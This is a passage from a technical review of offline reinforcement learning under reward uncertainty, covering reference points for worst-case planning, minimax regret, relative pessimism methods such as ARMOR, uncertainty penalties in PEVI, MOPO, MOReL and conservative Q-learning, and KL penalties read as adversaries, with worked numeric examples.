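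The average training features did best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe this is because the test maps resembled the training maps. The test maps contained lava, but the robot could usually still find a trajectory like those from training. The researchers expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. On a map with no such trajectory, perhaps because a flood has washed away the dirt paths, the reference would be behaviour the robot can't reproduce, so no available option would be certain to score zero.

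### One worst case per step or one per trajectory

A planner must also decide how often the worst-case hypothesis can change. It can add up a trajectory's rewards under each hypothesis and take the lowest total. Or it can take the lowest reward at each step, possibly from a different hypothesis each time, and add these up.

Suppose that under hypothesis A a mud cell has a reward of −10 and an ice cell has a reward of 0, and that hypothesis B swaps these values. A route that crosses one of each totals −10 under either hypothesis, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is −10. A planner that takes the worst case separately at each step scores each cell at −10 and the route at −20, which is lower than the total under either hypothesis. If there is a detour with a known total reward of −15, this planner takes it, while a planner that takes the worst case once, over the whole trajectory,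 crosses the mud and ice. Taking the worst case per step can never give a route a higher score than taking it once, and it strengthens the pull toward whatever the planner treats as known.

In Lavaland, minimising per step was substantially more robust than minimising once over the whole route, and this choice made a bigger difference than the choice of reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their inference is approximate, so the planner uses only a sample of the reward functions in the posterior. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being harmful, and the planner has ten sampled reward functions. To find the true worst case, a planner that minimises per step needs, for each terrain, at least one sample in which that terrain is harmful, and it has these about 95% of the time. A planner that minimises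 once needs at least one sample in which all three are harmful, which it has about 31% of the time.

If this explanation is right, the advantage would shrink with more samples, and only the extra caution would remain. Taking the minimum at each step also makes planning easier, because it gives each state one fixed, pessimistic reward that ordinary planning methods can use. A minimum over the whole trajectory doesn't break down into rewards for individual states.

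### Measuring against the best option under each hypothesis

Minimax regret needs no single option as its zero. It compares each option with the best one under the same hypothesis, so any constant added to that hypothesis cancels out. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to planning when the agent knows only that the reward function lies in some bounded set. The regret of a policy f under a reward r is

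max_g (r·g) − r·f,

where f and g stand for visitation distributions and g ranges over all policies. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can outperform it by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is true. For the robot with X and Y, randomising does slightly better than always taking X. If it takes X three times in four, its largest regret falls from 2 to 1.5.

Regan and Boutilier reject choosing the worst-case reward separately at each step when computing regret, because this would give the adversary too much power. Their planner therefore keeps the reward consistent over time, which takes a lot of computation. Each round of the exact method solves an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so it works only for small problems. An approximation that needs less computation had an average error well under 10%.

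They also used regret to decide what to ask a user. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the system asked a simulated user whether a reward was above or below a given number. It asked about rewards that were uncertain and that either its current policy or the adversary's would collect often. On average, it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions, even though the remaining reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Always asking about the widest interval cut this length to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

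The regret-based policies were also much closer to optimal under the true reward than the maximin policies were. Surprisingly, the regret-guided system soon had a better worst-case value than the systems designed to maximise that value, because its questions were more informative. In a server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, it asked about only 12% of them, while the maximin system asked about 68%. A regret planner can leave a reward uncertain if no plausible value would change the best policy. However, the simulated user always answered correctly and could judge any state and action, which most designers could not do.

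Minimax regret also behaves oddly, because adding an option the robot doesn't take can change its choice. Suppose the robot also has an option Z, which returns 0 under A and 9 under B. The best return under B rises from 4 to 9, so the largest regret becomes 7 for X, 6 for Y and 10 for Z. The robot now stays put, although the returns of X and Y haven't changed. This can't happen with a fixed reference point, because the scores of X and Y don't depend on what else is available.

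### A demonstrator as the zero

If an agent learns its reward from demonstrations, the demonstrator's behaviour is an obvious reference point. Brown and colleagues used it for the planner that avoided every red cell in their grid. They call the planner's objective baseline regret, although it compares the policy with the demonstrator rather than with the best policy under each hypothesis.

With a linear reward, the policy's return minus the demonstrator's is w·(μ_policy − μ_demo), where each μ lists the average discounted features. This difference is zero under every hypothesis if the features match. Suppose the demonstrator crosses three cells of an odd terrain whose weight is either −1 or +1. Relative to the demonstrator, a route with five such cells loses 2 if the weight is −1, and a route with none loses 3 if the weight is +1. If nothing else differs between the routes, only a route with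 exactly three has a worst case of 0, so a planner that compares itself to the demonstrator crosses the same amount of this terrain as the demonstrator did. A planner that instead values a route with none of this terrain at zero would avoid it completely.

This explains the result for the red cells. Any hypothesis that penalized red counted heavily against a route through red, while much of the penalty for white cells cancelled out because the demonstrator had incurred it too. Each of the two cautious planners did better on its own measure. The returns of the planner that used plain returns varied less across the sampled rewards, and the planner that used baseline regret had better worst cases relative to the demonstrator.

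*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that a demonstrator can be suboptimal in ways the agent is confident about. If nearly all the probability is on rewards that make some state bad, visiting that state less than the demonstrator did is an improvement under nearly every hypothesis. The agent can then outperform the demonstrator on features whose value it is confident about and imitate on the rest.

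Matching the demonstrator too closely causes a different problem. Brown and colleagues also tested LPAL, an earlier method that plans for the worst case and penalises the largest deviation from the demonstrated features. It avoided the red cells, but because it tried to match the demonstrator's features exactly, its policy was highly random and didn't always reach the exit quickly.

### When people only state preferences

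In offline preference-based learning, the agent infers a reward from a fixed set of human choices between pairs of trajectories. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The agent therefore can't infer the absolute reward of any single trajectory, however many choices the data include.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward function that explains the choices almost as well as the best-fitting one does. They then choose the policy

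π = argmax_π min_r [J(π; r) − E_ref r(τ)],

where J(π; r) is the policy's expected return under r and E_ref r(τ) is the average reward of trajectories from a reference distribution. The subtraction turns every score into a difference, which is the only thing the data constrain. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later used the same construction and called the reference policy essential for the same reason.

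The reference could be any known distribution, but Zhan and colleagues recommend the one that produced one of the two trajectories in each pair, because of a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of a target policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the contrast between target and reference. If the target is the reference itself, there is no contrast and the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour that produced those trajectories.

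Preferences over whole trajectories also make it harder for a policy to count as familiar, because a policy can take only familiar steps and still produce trajectories that are rare in the data. Jiang and Xie give an example, in a discussion of a different estimation problem, with one state and two actions that the data-collecting policy chose at random with equal probability. A policy that always takes the first action does so twice as often as the data-collecting policy at each step, so its ten-step trajectory is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely under the policy as in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of individual steps isn't enough to guarantee learning from trajectory comparisons, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps. Much less trajectory coverage can be enough if the reward has a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

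### A guarantee of doing no worse

Other offline learners observe rewards, so they don't need a reference for this reason. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces one to get a guarantee. Its learner uses relative pessimism, which means maximising its worst-case advantage over the policy that collected the data. A second network, the critic, is trained to produce value estimates that fit the data but rate the learner as low as possible relative to that policy. A coefficient β controls how closely the critic must fit the observed rewards and transitions. At β = 0 the critic ignores them, and the learner can only imitate the policy that collected the data.

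If the critic can represent the true values and the learner can represent the data-collecting policy, the ideal solution does at least as well as that policy for every β. The proof uses the fact that the data-collecting policy's worst-case advantage over itself is zero, as X's was when X was the reference. Absolute pessimism, which maximises the worst-case return without a reference, gives this guarantee only for well-chosen settings. This matters offline because the learner can't test settings in the real environment. On one benchmark task, Cheng and colleagues found that their method beat the data-collecting policy for β anywhere from 0.01 to 10. *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later added the same objective to another learner. Without it, that learner was robust to overestimated values only near its best parameters.

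The policy that collected the data isn't always the one to improve on. A company may have a driving rule in use but logs from something else. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow any reference policy. Their method, ARMOR, keeps a set of models that fit the data, each of which specifies both rewards and transitions, and solves

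π = argmax_π min_M [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)].

The learner can always choose the reference policy, which scores zero under every model, so the learner's best worst-case score is at least zero. If the true model is in the set, the learned policy's real advantage over the reference is at least its worst-case score. The learned policy is therefore no worse than the reference, even if the data don't cover the reference at all.

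Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 in the leftmost cell and 1 in the rightmost. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. An ordinary offline learner goes left because the data cover nothing better. ARMOR plans against the model in which the reference policy outperforms it by the most, and in that model the right end has a high reward. To avoid doing worse than the reference there, ARMOR must also go right, so it falls back on the reference policy even though this takes it outside the data.

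This works well if the reference is good. If the rightmost cell had given no reward, the learner's data would have been the same, so it would still have gone right and given up the 0.1 reward it had seen in the data. The guarantee would still hold, because the reference would also have received nothing.

The researchers trained reference policies to imitate experts and paired them with 14 lower-quality datasets from simulated walking robots and robot hands. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and strictly better on 5. "No worse" meant only that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test, and the learner had an advantage because its policy was a correction added to the reference's actions. The reference clearly mattered, since on three of the robot-hand tasks ARMOR scored below 7 without an expert reference, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an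 expert about 100. With the expert reference, it performed about as well as the expert or better. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if training doesn't find a model close to the worst one, and that other settings still need tuning.

### The reference is part of the goal

An earlier version of this work, by Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, shows how closely these rules are related. All of them choose a policy by

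max_π min_M [J_M(π) + ψ(M)],

where ψ(M) is a constant for each model. With ψ = 0, this is absolute pessimism. If ψ(M) is minus the reference policy's return, it is relative pessimism, and if ψ(M) is minus the best return possible in M, it is minimax regret. The offsets in Lavaland have the same form, with reward hypotheses in place of models. Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance between their method and relative pessimism superficial, because the reasons for subtracting a reference differ. But with the same hypotheses and the same reference, the two rules would choose the same policy.

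Xie and colleagues prove that a planner can't avoid choosing a reference by starting with any policy, improving on it, making the result the new reference and repeating. If some policy were better than the chosen one by a fixed margin in every model, it would also have a higher worst case under the rule used to choose, whatever the constants were, so it would have been chosen instead. A policy chosen by any of these rules therefore can't gain from another round of relative pessimism, and neither can the best policy for any single model in the set, even the most optimistic one.

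X and Y are both stuck in this way, since the robot keeps whichever one is the reference. Xie and colleagues conclude that the reference policy defines the learning goal and that the designer has to choose it. A designer who wants the best guaranteed return should have the robot stay put, and one who wants it never to do worse than its usual route under either hypothesis should have it take that route. Hypotheses A and B don't determine which of these the designer wants.

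## How do uncertainty penalties keep an offline learner inside its data?

ARMOR compares policies across a set of models. Most offline learners use a simpler method, making one estimate of what each action is worth and subtracting an uncertainty penalty. The penalty corrects an error that comes from picking the best of many noisy estimates and also keeps the learner near its data.

### Why rarely tried actions look too good

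Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, but the rewards in the dataset are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. Nine of the actions occur 100 times each and the tenth occurs once. The averages for the nine will mostly lie within 0.2 of zero, while the single reward for the tenth could easily be 1 or −1. A learner that picks the highest average will pick the tenth action in about 44% of such datasets. In those datasets, it will expect a reward of about 0.9 on average, although the action's true value is 0.

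Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. Each average is unbiased, so the errors would cancel out if the learner chose its action without looking at the averages. But the learner uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose between them, so it favours actions whose errors happen to be positive, and the largest errors come from the smallest samples. An agent that could still act would soon discover the error by trying the tenth action again, but an offline learner can't collect new data.

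The problem gets worse over several steps because an action's estimated value includes the value of the best action in the next state. If the learner overrates a rare action there, it also overrates every earlier action that leads to it.

### One choice with a penalty

A simple penalty is c/√n, where n is the number of times the action occurs in the data and c is a constant. The square root appears because the typical error of an average is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose a familiar action has an average reward of 0.60 over 100 tries, and a rare action has an average of 0.90 over 4 tries.

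| c | Familiar action | Rare action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Rare |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Rare |
| 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.525 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Familiar |

The right value of c depends on how noisy the rewards are and on the required confidence level. If the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, setting c to 1.645σ puts the score below the true mean in 95% of datasets. The rare action scores higher when σ = 0.3 (c is about 0.49), but the familiar one does when σ = 0.5 (c is about 0.82).

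At c = 1, three more tries of the rare action would reverse the choice if its average stayed at 0.90, since 0.90 − 1/√7 is about 0.52, but the offline learner can't make them. An online learner often adds the same quantity as a bonus, which would raise the rare action's score to 1.40 and the familiar one's to 0.70, so it would try the rare action. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

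### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the end of the task, where the remaining value is 0. At each step h it does the following:

1. For every state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the pessimistic value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a).
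3. It raises any negative result to 0, and lowers any result above H − h + 1, the highest return still possible, to that number.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when it moves on to step h − 1.

Before the limits in item 3, the calculation is

Q_h(s, a) = estimate of [r + V_{h+1}(s′)] − Γ_h(s, a),

where s′ is the next state and V_{h+1} is its pessimistic value. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, it is at least as big as the estimate's error for every state, action and step. If it is, no pessimistic value exceeds the return that the learned policy would really get from that state.

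Penalties add up along a path because the estimate for each step includes the penalized value of the next. Suppose c = 1 and a robot can either take a familiar exit, which scores 0.50, or enter a corridor of three steps that gives a reward of 1 at the end. The data contain each corridor step only 4 times, so each step has a penalty of 0.5. The last step is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the middle step is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the first step is worth 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which the algorithm raises to 0. The robot therefore takes the exit, although the corridor's estimated value without penalties is twice as high.

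The robot would stay out of the corridor even if the first step into it were thoroughly familiar. Suppose the data contain 10,000 entries into the corridor, but nearly every robot that entered turned back. The penalty on entering is then only 0.01, but the next state is still worth almost nothing, so the robot doesn't enter.

Counting works only if the learner sees the same states repeatedly. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of features φ and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty becomes

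Γ = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ over the data,

where β sets its overall size, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Λ invertible. With one feature per state-action pair, this reduces to β/√(n + λ). Otherwise, it measures how often the data vary in the direction of φ. For example, suppose λ = 1 and the data contain 100 records with features (1, 0, 0) and 100 with (0, 1, 0). A pair with features (0.7, 0.7, 0) has never occurred, but its penalty is only about 0.1β, because the data cover both of its features separately. A pair with features (0, 0, 1) has a penalty of β. The Lavaland robot that saw 50 raw numbers per cell avoided lava for a similar reason.

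### What the penalty guarantees

Jiang and Xie introduce the whole theory with an argument about a single choice. Suppose every action's penalised score is a valid lower bound on its true value. The learner picks the action with the highest lower bound, so its choice is worth at least as much as the lower bound of any other action b. Relative to b, the learner therefore loses at most the gap between b's true value and b's lower bound, which is at most twice b's penalty. In the example with c = 1, the learner loses at most 0.2 relative to the familiar action. Relative to the rare action, the limit is 1.0, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

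Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent for whole policies. The learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

2 Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

which is twice the total penalty that the optimal policy π* would collect on its own path. Large penalties elsewhere don't matter. The same argument works for any other policy, so the learner can compete with every policy that the data cover well, even if the optimal policy isn't one of them. The guarantee says nothing useful about policies that the data cover badly.

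Without pessimism, the data must cover every policy the learner might choose, because any of them could look good by chance. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this requirement is with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has over a million paths, so at least one of them gets no more than a millionth of the data, however the data are collected. To do well in the same tree, a pessimistic learner needs good data on only one good path.

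An offline learner can stay inside its data without copying the policy that produced them. If that policy took the best action in some state only 10% of the time, 1,000 visits to that state would still provide about 100 examples of the action. The learner could then take it every time, and Jin and colleagues note that a learner can outperform the original policy this way.

They also prove that, under their linear assumptions, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The worst case here means the hardest environments that a dataset might have come from. In a particular environment, the rare action may be excellent, and a less pessimistic learner would then do better.

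*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results from 2018 to 2025, treats coverage as the main constraint on offline learning. Steier writes that if the coverage ratio for the target policy is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. The survey recommends that practitioners estimate coverage first and hold back a policy if coverage is poor. It also notes that existing guarantees assume the learner's class of functions can represent the truth exactly, and that researchers understand little about what happens when it can't.

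A learner also usually can't calculate a policy's coverage ratio, because the ratio depends on how the environment responds to that policy. Jiang and Xie describe a way around this that needs no explicit penalty. The learner keeps every value function that fits the data well enough and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Where the data are thin, many functions fit, so the lowest value is very low. This has the same kind of guarantee as a penalty, but searching over all policies and functions is usually impractical. A version that needs less computation alternates between finding the value function that rates the current policy lowest and shifting the policy toward actions that this function rates highly. The guarantees still depend on assumptions about the class of value functions. One common assumption can hold for a small class but fail for a larger one, so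 a bigger neural network won't necessarily satisfy it.

### Penalties from a learned model

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply the penalty to a learned model of the environment. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, let the networks generate short imaginary trajectories that start from states in the data, and train a policy on these along with the real records. An ordinary learner would exploit the model's mistakes, for example by finding an action that the model wrongly predicts will launch the robot forward. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

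r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ is a penalty coefficient (a different λ from the one in Λ). A policy's return in the model can only be wrong to the extent that the policy visits pairs where the model is wrong. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, the penalised return is therefore a lower bound on the real one. The theory sets λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward, because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect all later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, and an error of just 0.01 in the predicted distribution costs 0.99, nearly the largest reward available. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, since they have no estimate of u that is guaranteed to be large enough.

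In practice, they set u to the largest standard deviation any of their networks predicts for the outcome. This mostly measures chance, like the one-in-ten fall in the icy yard, so more data won't remove the penalty. A learner with this penalty prefers predictable states, which aren't necessarily the familiar ones. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried only this measure and that later researchers tried others in the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes MOPO-style penalties as typically based on disagreement between the networks, which shrinks as data accumulate. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) likewise penalises epistemic uncertainty, in a system for real robots.

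Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO had a higher average score than the same kind of learner without a penalty on 11 of the 12, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The exception was a one-legged hopper whose dataset included expert behaviour. MOPO scored 23.7 there, the learner without a penalty scored 56.0, and copying the actions in the data scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even with expert data. In theory, a well-calibrated penalty should prevent this, because it should be small for expert behaviour that is in the data, so the likely causes are the estimate of u and the choice of λ.

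In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) instead classify each state-action pair as known or unknown. They train four networks and label a pair unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. In the learner's model, an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering HALT is worth −100.

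The difference between the two methods matters for short excursions outside the data. Suppose a shortcut would gain 5 points but includes one step that the model predicts poorly. If MOPO's penalty on that step is 2, its learner takes the shortcut. If MOReL labels the step unknown, its model sends the learner to HALT before it can collect the 5 points. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage of MOPO's softer penalty. But if the penalty underestimates the model's error, MOPO's learner can take a step that it should have avoided.

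MOReL's guarantee depends on when the best policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. If this happens at step T, the learned policy's return can fall short of the best policy's by at most about 200 × 0.99^T, ignoring smaller terms and assuming rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. This bound is about 1.3 for T = 500. For T = 10 it is about 181, which barely limits the shortfall, since returns can differ by at most 200.

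MOReL's performance depends heavily on its data. Kidambi and colleagues compared two datasets of the same size, one from a partly trained policy and one from a policy that acted at random. For a simulated four-legged robot, MOReL's policy earned 3,663 with the first and 1,001 with the second. In another test, a planner that used a learned model without pessimism did about as well as earlier offline methods at first, but its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. Learning was stable with the HALT state. On the D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6, but Kidambi and colleagues took MOPO's scores from the MOPO paper. The two methods also differ in more than their penalties, so the comparison doesn't show that a hard boundary is better.

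*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version, which ends the imaginary trajectory when it reaches an unknown region. This is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of 0. Whether that deters the learner depends on the other rewards. If every ordinary step earned −1, for instance because the designer wanted the robot to finish quickly, the learner would head for the unknown because ending the trajectory would look like the best outcome. This is the reference-point problem again, and a negative HALT reward avoids it only if it is at least as bad as anything in the known region.

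### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does without both a model and an estimate of uncertainty. It learns a Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking an action and then following the policy. During training, it minimises

α · [average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over actions in the data] + ½ · (squared error in fitting the data),

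as *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it out. Here μ is usually the policy that the learner is currently considering. The first part lowers the values of actions that this policy likes and raises the values of actions in the data. The second part holds values near what the data support, but it has little hold on actions that the data rarely contain, so those values fall furthest.

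For a single choice, we can solve this exactly. If m(a) is an action's average reward and p(a) is its share of the data, the minimum is at

Q(a) = m(a) − α · (μ(a)/p(a) − 1).

If μ chooses each of the same two actions, with 100 and 4 observations, half the time and α = 0.05, the rare action's value falls from 0.90 to 0.30, while the familiar action's value rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.624. This version of the method guarantees a low estimate only for the policy as a whole, so the estimate for a single action can be too high, as the familiar action's is here. The policy's estimated value is 0.462, well below the 0.75 that the averages imply.

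*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates this underestimate to how far the policy departs from the one that produced the data, as measured by the Pearson χ² divergence. For a policy that always takes the same action, the divergence is 1/p − 1, where p is that action's share of the data. This is 0.04 for the familiar action and 25 for the rare one.

None of these formulas includes the sample size. If the dataset were 100 times as large, with the same proportions and averages, the rare action would have 400 observations. At c = 1, the count-based penalty would fall to 0.05, and the rare action would be preferred by 0.85 to 0.59. Conservative Q-learning with the same α would still value it at 0.30, because its share of the data would be unchanged. Someone would have to lower α to benefit from the extra data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a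 tutorial, also notes that the method tends to underestimate values too much.

### Unknown rewards and unknown movements

The penalty in pessimistic value iteration covers errors in both the estimated reward and the estimated next state. The theory behind MOPO and MOReL covers only errors in the next state, because both assume a known reward function. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points this out before analysing a version of MOReL that also learns its reward. Yu and colleagues mention a simple extension that treats the reward as one more coordinate of the next state, so that the same penalty covers both.

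A learner can leave its data much more easily when it knows the reward function. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the data came from a simulated two-legged cheetah that had learned to run. The researchers replaced the recorded rewards with new ones that also favoured jumping. MOPO's policy earned an average return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best trajectory in the data and 2,971 for the learner without a penalty. The new reward function applied to every height the cheetah could reach, so only the physics was uncertain, and the learner's model could extrapolate that.

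A penalty based only on uncertainty about the dynamics doesn't protect against a hazard that the reward function omits. If a delivery robot's logs contain thousands of trips across a flower bed, MOPO's penalty there is small and the robot drives over the flowers. Inverse reward design would make the same robot cautious because its designer never thought about flower beds.

Datasets often contain many more movements than rewards, because a sensor can record movements automatically while a person may have to judge each outcome. Suppose a robot has crossed dirt and gravel 2,500 times each. People have rated 100 of the dirt crossings, averaging 0.60, and 4 of the gravel crossings, averaging 0.90. For simplicity, let the total penalty be 1/√(number of rewards) + 1/√(number of movements).

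| Treatment of crossings without a rating | Dirt | Gravel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0.40 | −0.10 | Dirt |
| Fill in the average rating and count it as observed | 0.56 | 0.86 | Gravel |
| Fill in a reward of 0 and count it as observed | −0.02 | −0.04 | Dirt |
| Use them for movement only | 0.48 | 0.38 | Dirt |

Filling in average ratings makes 4 gravel ratings look like 2,500, so the penalty almost disappears and the learner again overrates the rare case. Filling in zeros seems cautious here only because the ratings are positive. If people had used negative numbers to rate the damage from each crossing, zeros would make the unrated crossings look harmless. Using unrated crossings only to learn about movement lets the learner benefit from all its data and stay unsure about the reward. More driving could remove only 0.02 of gravel's penalty, and the other 0.5 depends on how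 many more gravel crossings people rate.

An error about where an action leads can also distort more of the predicted return than an error about its reward. If the learner overestimates the reward for a crossing by 0.1, each visit adds at most 0.1 to its estimate of the return, after discounting. If it is wrong about where the crossing leads, its predictions for every later step may be wrong too, which is why MOPO's theoretical coefficient grows with 1/(1 − γ).

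A learner that infers its reward from demonstrations can penalise disagreement between reward hypotheses, since it has no ratings to count. Ordinary movement logs still help it. Suppose an expert drove the robot only along the dirt path, but the logs include movements all over the yard. The reward off the path is uncertain, but the learner can use the logs to predict how the robot moves there and plan a way back if it slides off. With the expert's drive alone, it would have no reliable model of the ground between the robot and the path.

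All these penalties measure how well the data determine the recorded reward, which is still a proxy. If people rated another 996 gravel crossings at 0.90, gravel's reward penalty would fall to about 0.03 and the robot would choose gravel. The penalty would be just as small if none of the raters had noticed that the gravel was damaging a tree's roots.

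## Does a wider set of possible rewards always confine the agent more?

A wider set of possible rewards doesn't always keep the agent closer to familiar behaviour, because the effect depends on the set's shape. Inverse reward design plans for the worst reward in a set, while offline learners subtract a penalty for leaving their data. Some of these penalties amount to worst-case planning, and a stronger penalty then corresponds to a wider set. Widening the set that matches the most common penalty returns the agent to a reference policy. Widening other sets can leave its choice unchanged, make it end the task early, or make it spread its visits over places it hardly knows.

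### The adversary behind a penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse penalties for departing from a reference policy π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often the agent's policy π and the reference take each action. For a single choice, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

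so a small β means a strong penalty.

Now remove the penalty and imagine an adversary that sees the policy and then subtracts a cut c(a) from each action's reward. A negative cut raises the reward. The adversary tries to make the policy's average reward as low as possible, but its cuts have to satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp(β c(a)) ≤ 1.

This is the constraint that Brekelmans and colleagues give for the KL penalty in their Proposition 1. It costs the agent exactly as much as the penalty did. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so

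β Σ π(a) c(a) − Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) = Σ π(a) log(π₀(a) exp(β c(a)) / π(a)) ≤ log Σ π₀(a) exp(β c(a)) ≤ 0.

The policy's average cut is therefore at most the penalty. The adversary reaches this limit with c(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), because the sum in the constraint is then Σ π(a) = 1. An agent that maximises its penalised reward therefore also maximises its lowest average reward over this set.

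No single term in the constraint can exceed 1, so the adversary can cut an action's reward by at most log(1/π₀(a))/β. It approaches this limit by making the other rewards very large. Suppose the reference takes a common action with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. The limits are about 0.105/β for the common action and 2.30/β for the rare one, so the rare action can lose about 22 times as much.

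Let the common action's estimated reward be 0 and the rare action's be 1. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(β r(a)).

| β | Largest cut, common action | Largest cut, rare action | Probability of rare action | Worst-case average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 23.0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

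Lowering β widens the set, because any cuts that satisfy the constraint for one β also satisfy it for every smaller β. As the set widens, the agent goes back to taking the rare action about a tenth of the time, as the reference does.

It returns there because the adversary can't push the reference policy's average reward below its estimate of 0.1. The constraint implies that Σ π₀(a) c(a) is never positive, however wide the set is. This is another form of the reference-point effect described earlier. At β = 1, always taking the rare action has a worst case of 1 − 2.30 = −1.30, and always taking the common action has a worst case of about −0.11. The best policy mixes them. Against that mixture, the adversary cuts the rare action's reward by 0.84 and raises the common action's by 0.16, so both are worth 0.16 and the agent has no reason to change its mixture. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that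 the adversary generally makes all the actions the best policy takes equally rewarding.

With continuous actions, the agent settles between the reference and the best action. Suppose the reference draws actions from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, and the estimated reward is −½(a − a*)², which is highest at a*. The best policy then has mean (m + βa*)/(1 + β), which is halfway from m to a* at β = 1 but only 9% of the way at β = 0.1. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a toy task with 10,000 recorded actions scattered around one point. The researchers trained policies with three kinds of imitation penalty, and even the policy closest to the best action stopped between that action and the centre of the data.

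### What this set has to do with uncertainty

The penalty determines the set of rewards, whether or not those rewards are plausible. If the reference policy took the rare action 100,000 times in a million records, its reward would be well known. The adversary could still cut it by up to 2.30/β, because the limit depends on the action's share of the records and not on their number, as conservative Q-learning's penalty did. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that methods that lower the values of unsupported actions can't always distinguish unreliable actions from good ones that the data undersample. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could turn uncertainty about its reward into a penalty of this kind. To do so sensibly, someone would have to choose β and π₀ so that the set matched the agent's actual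 uncertainty.

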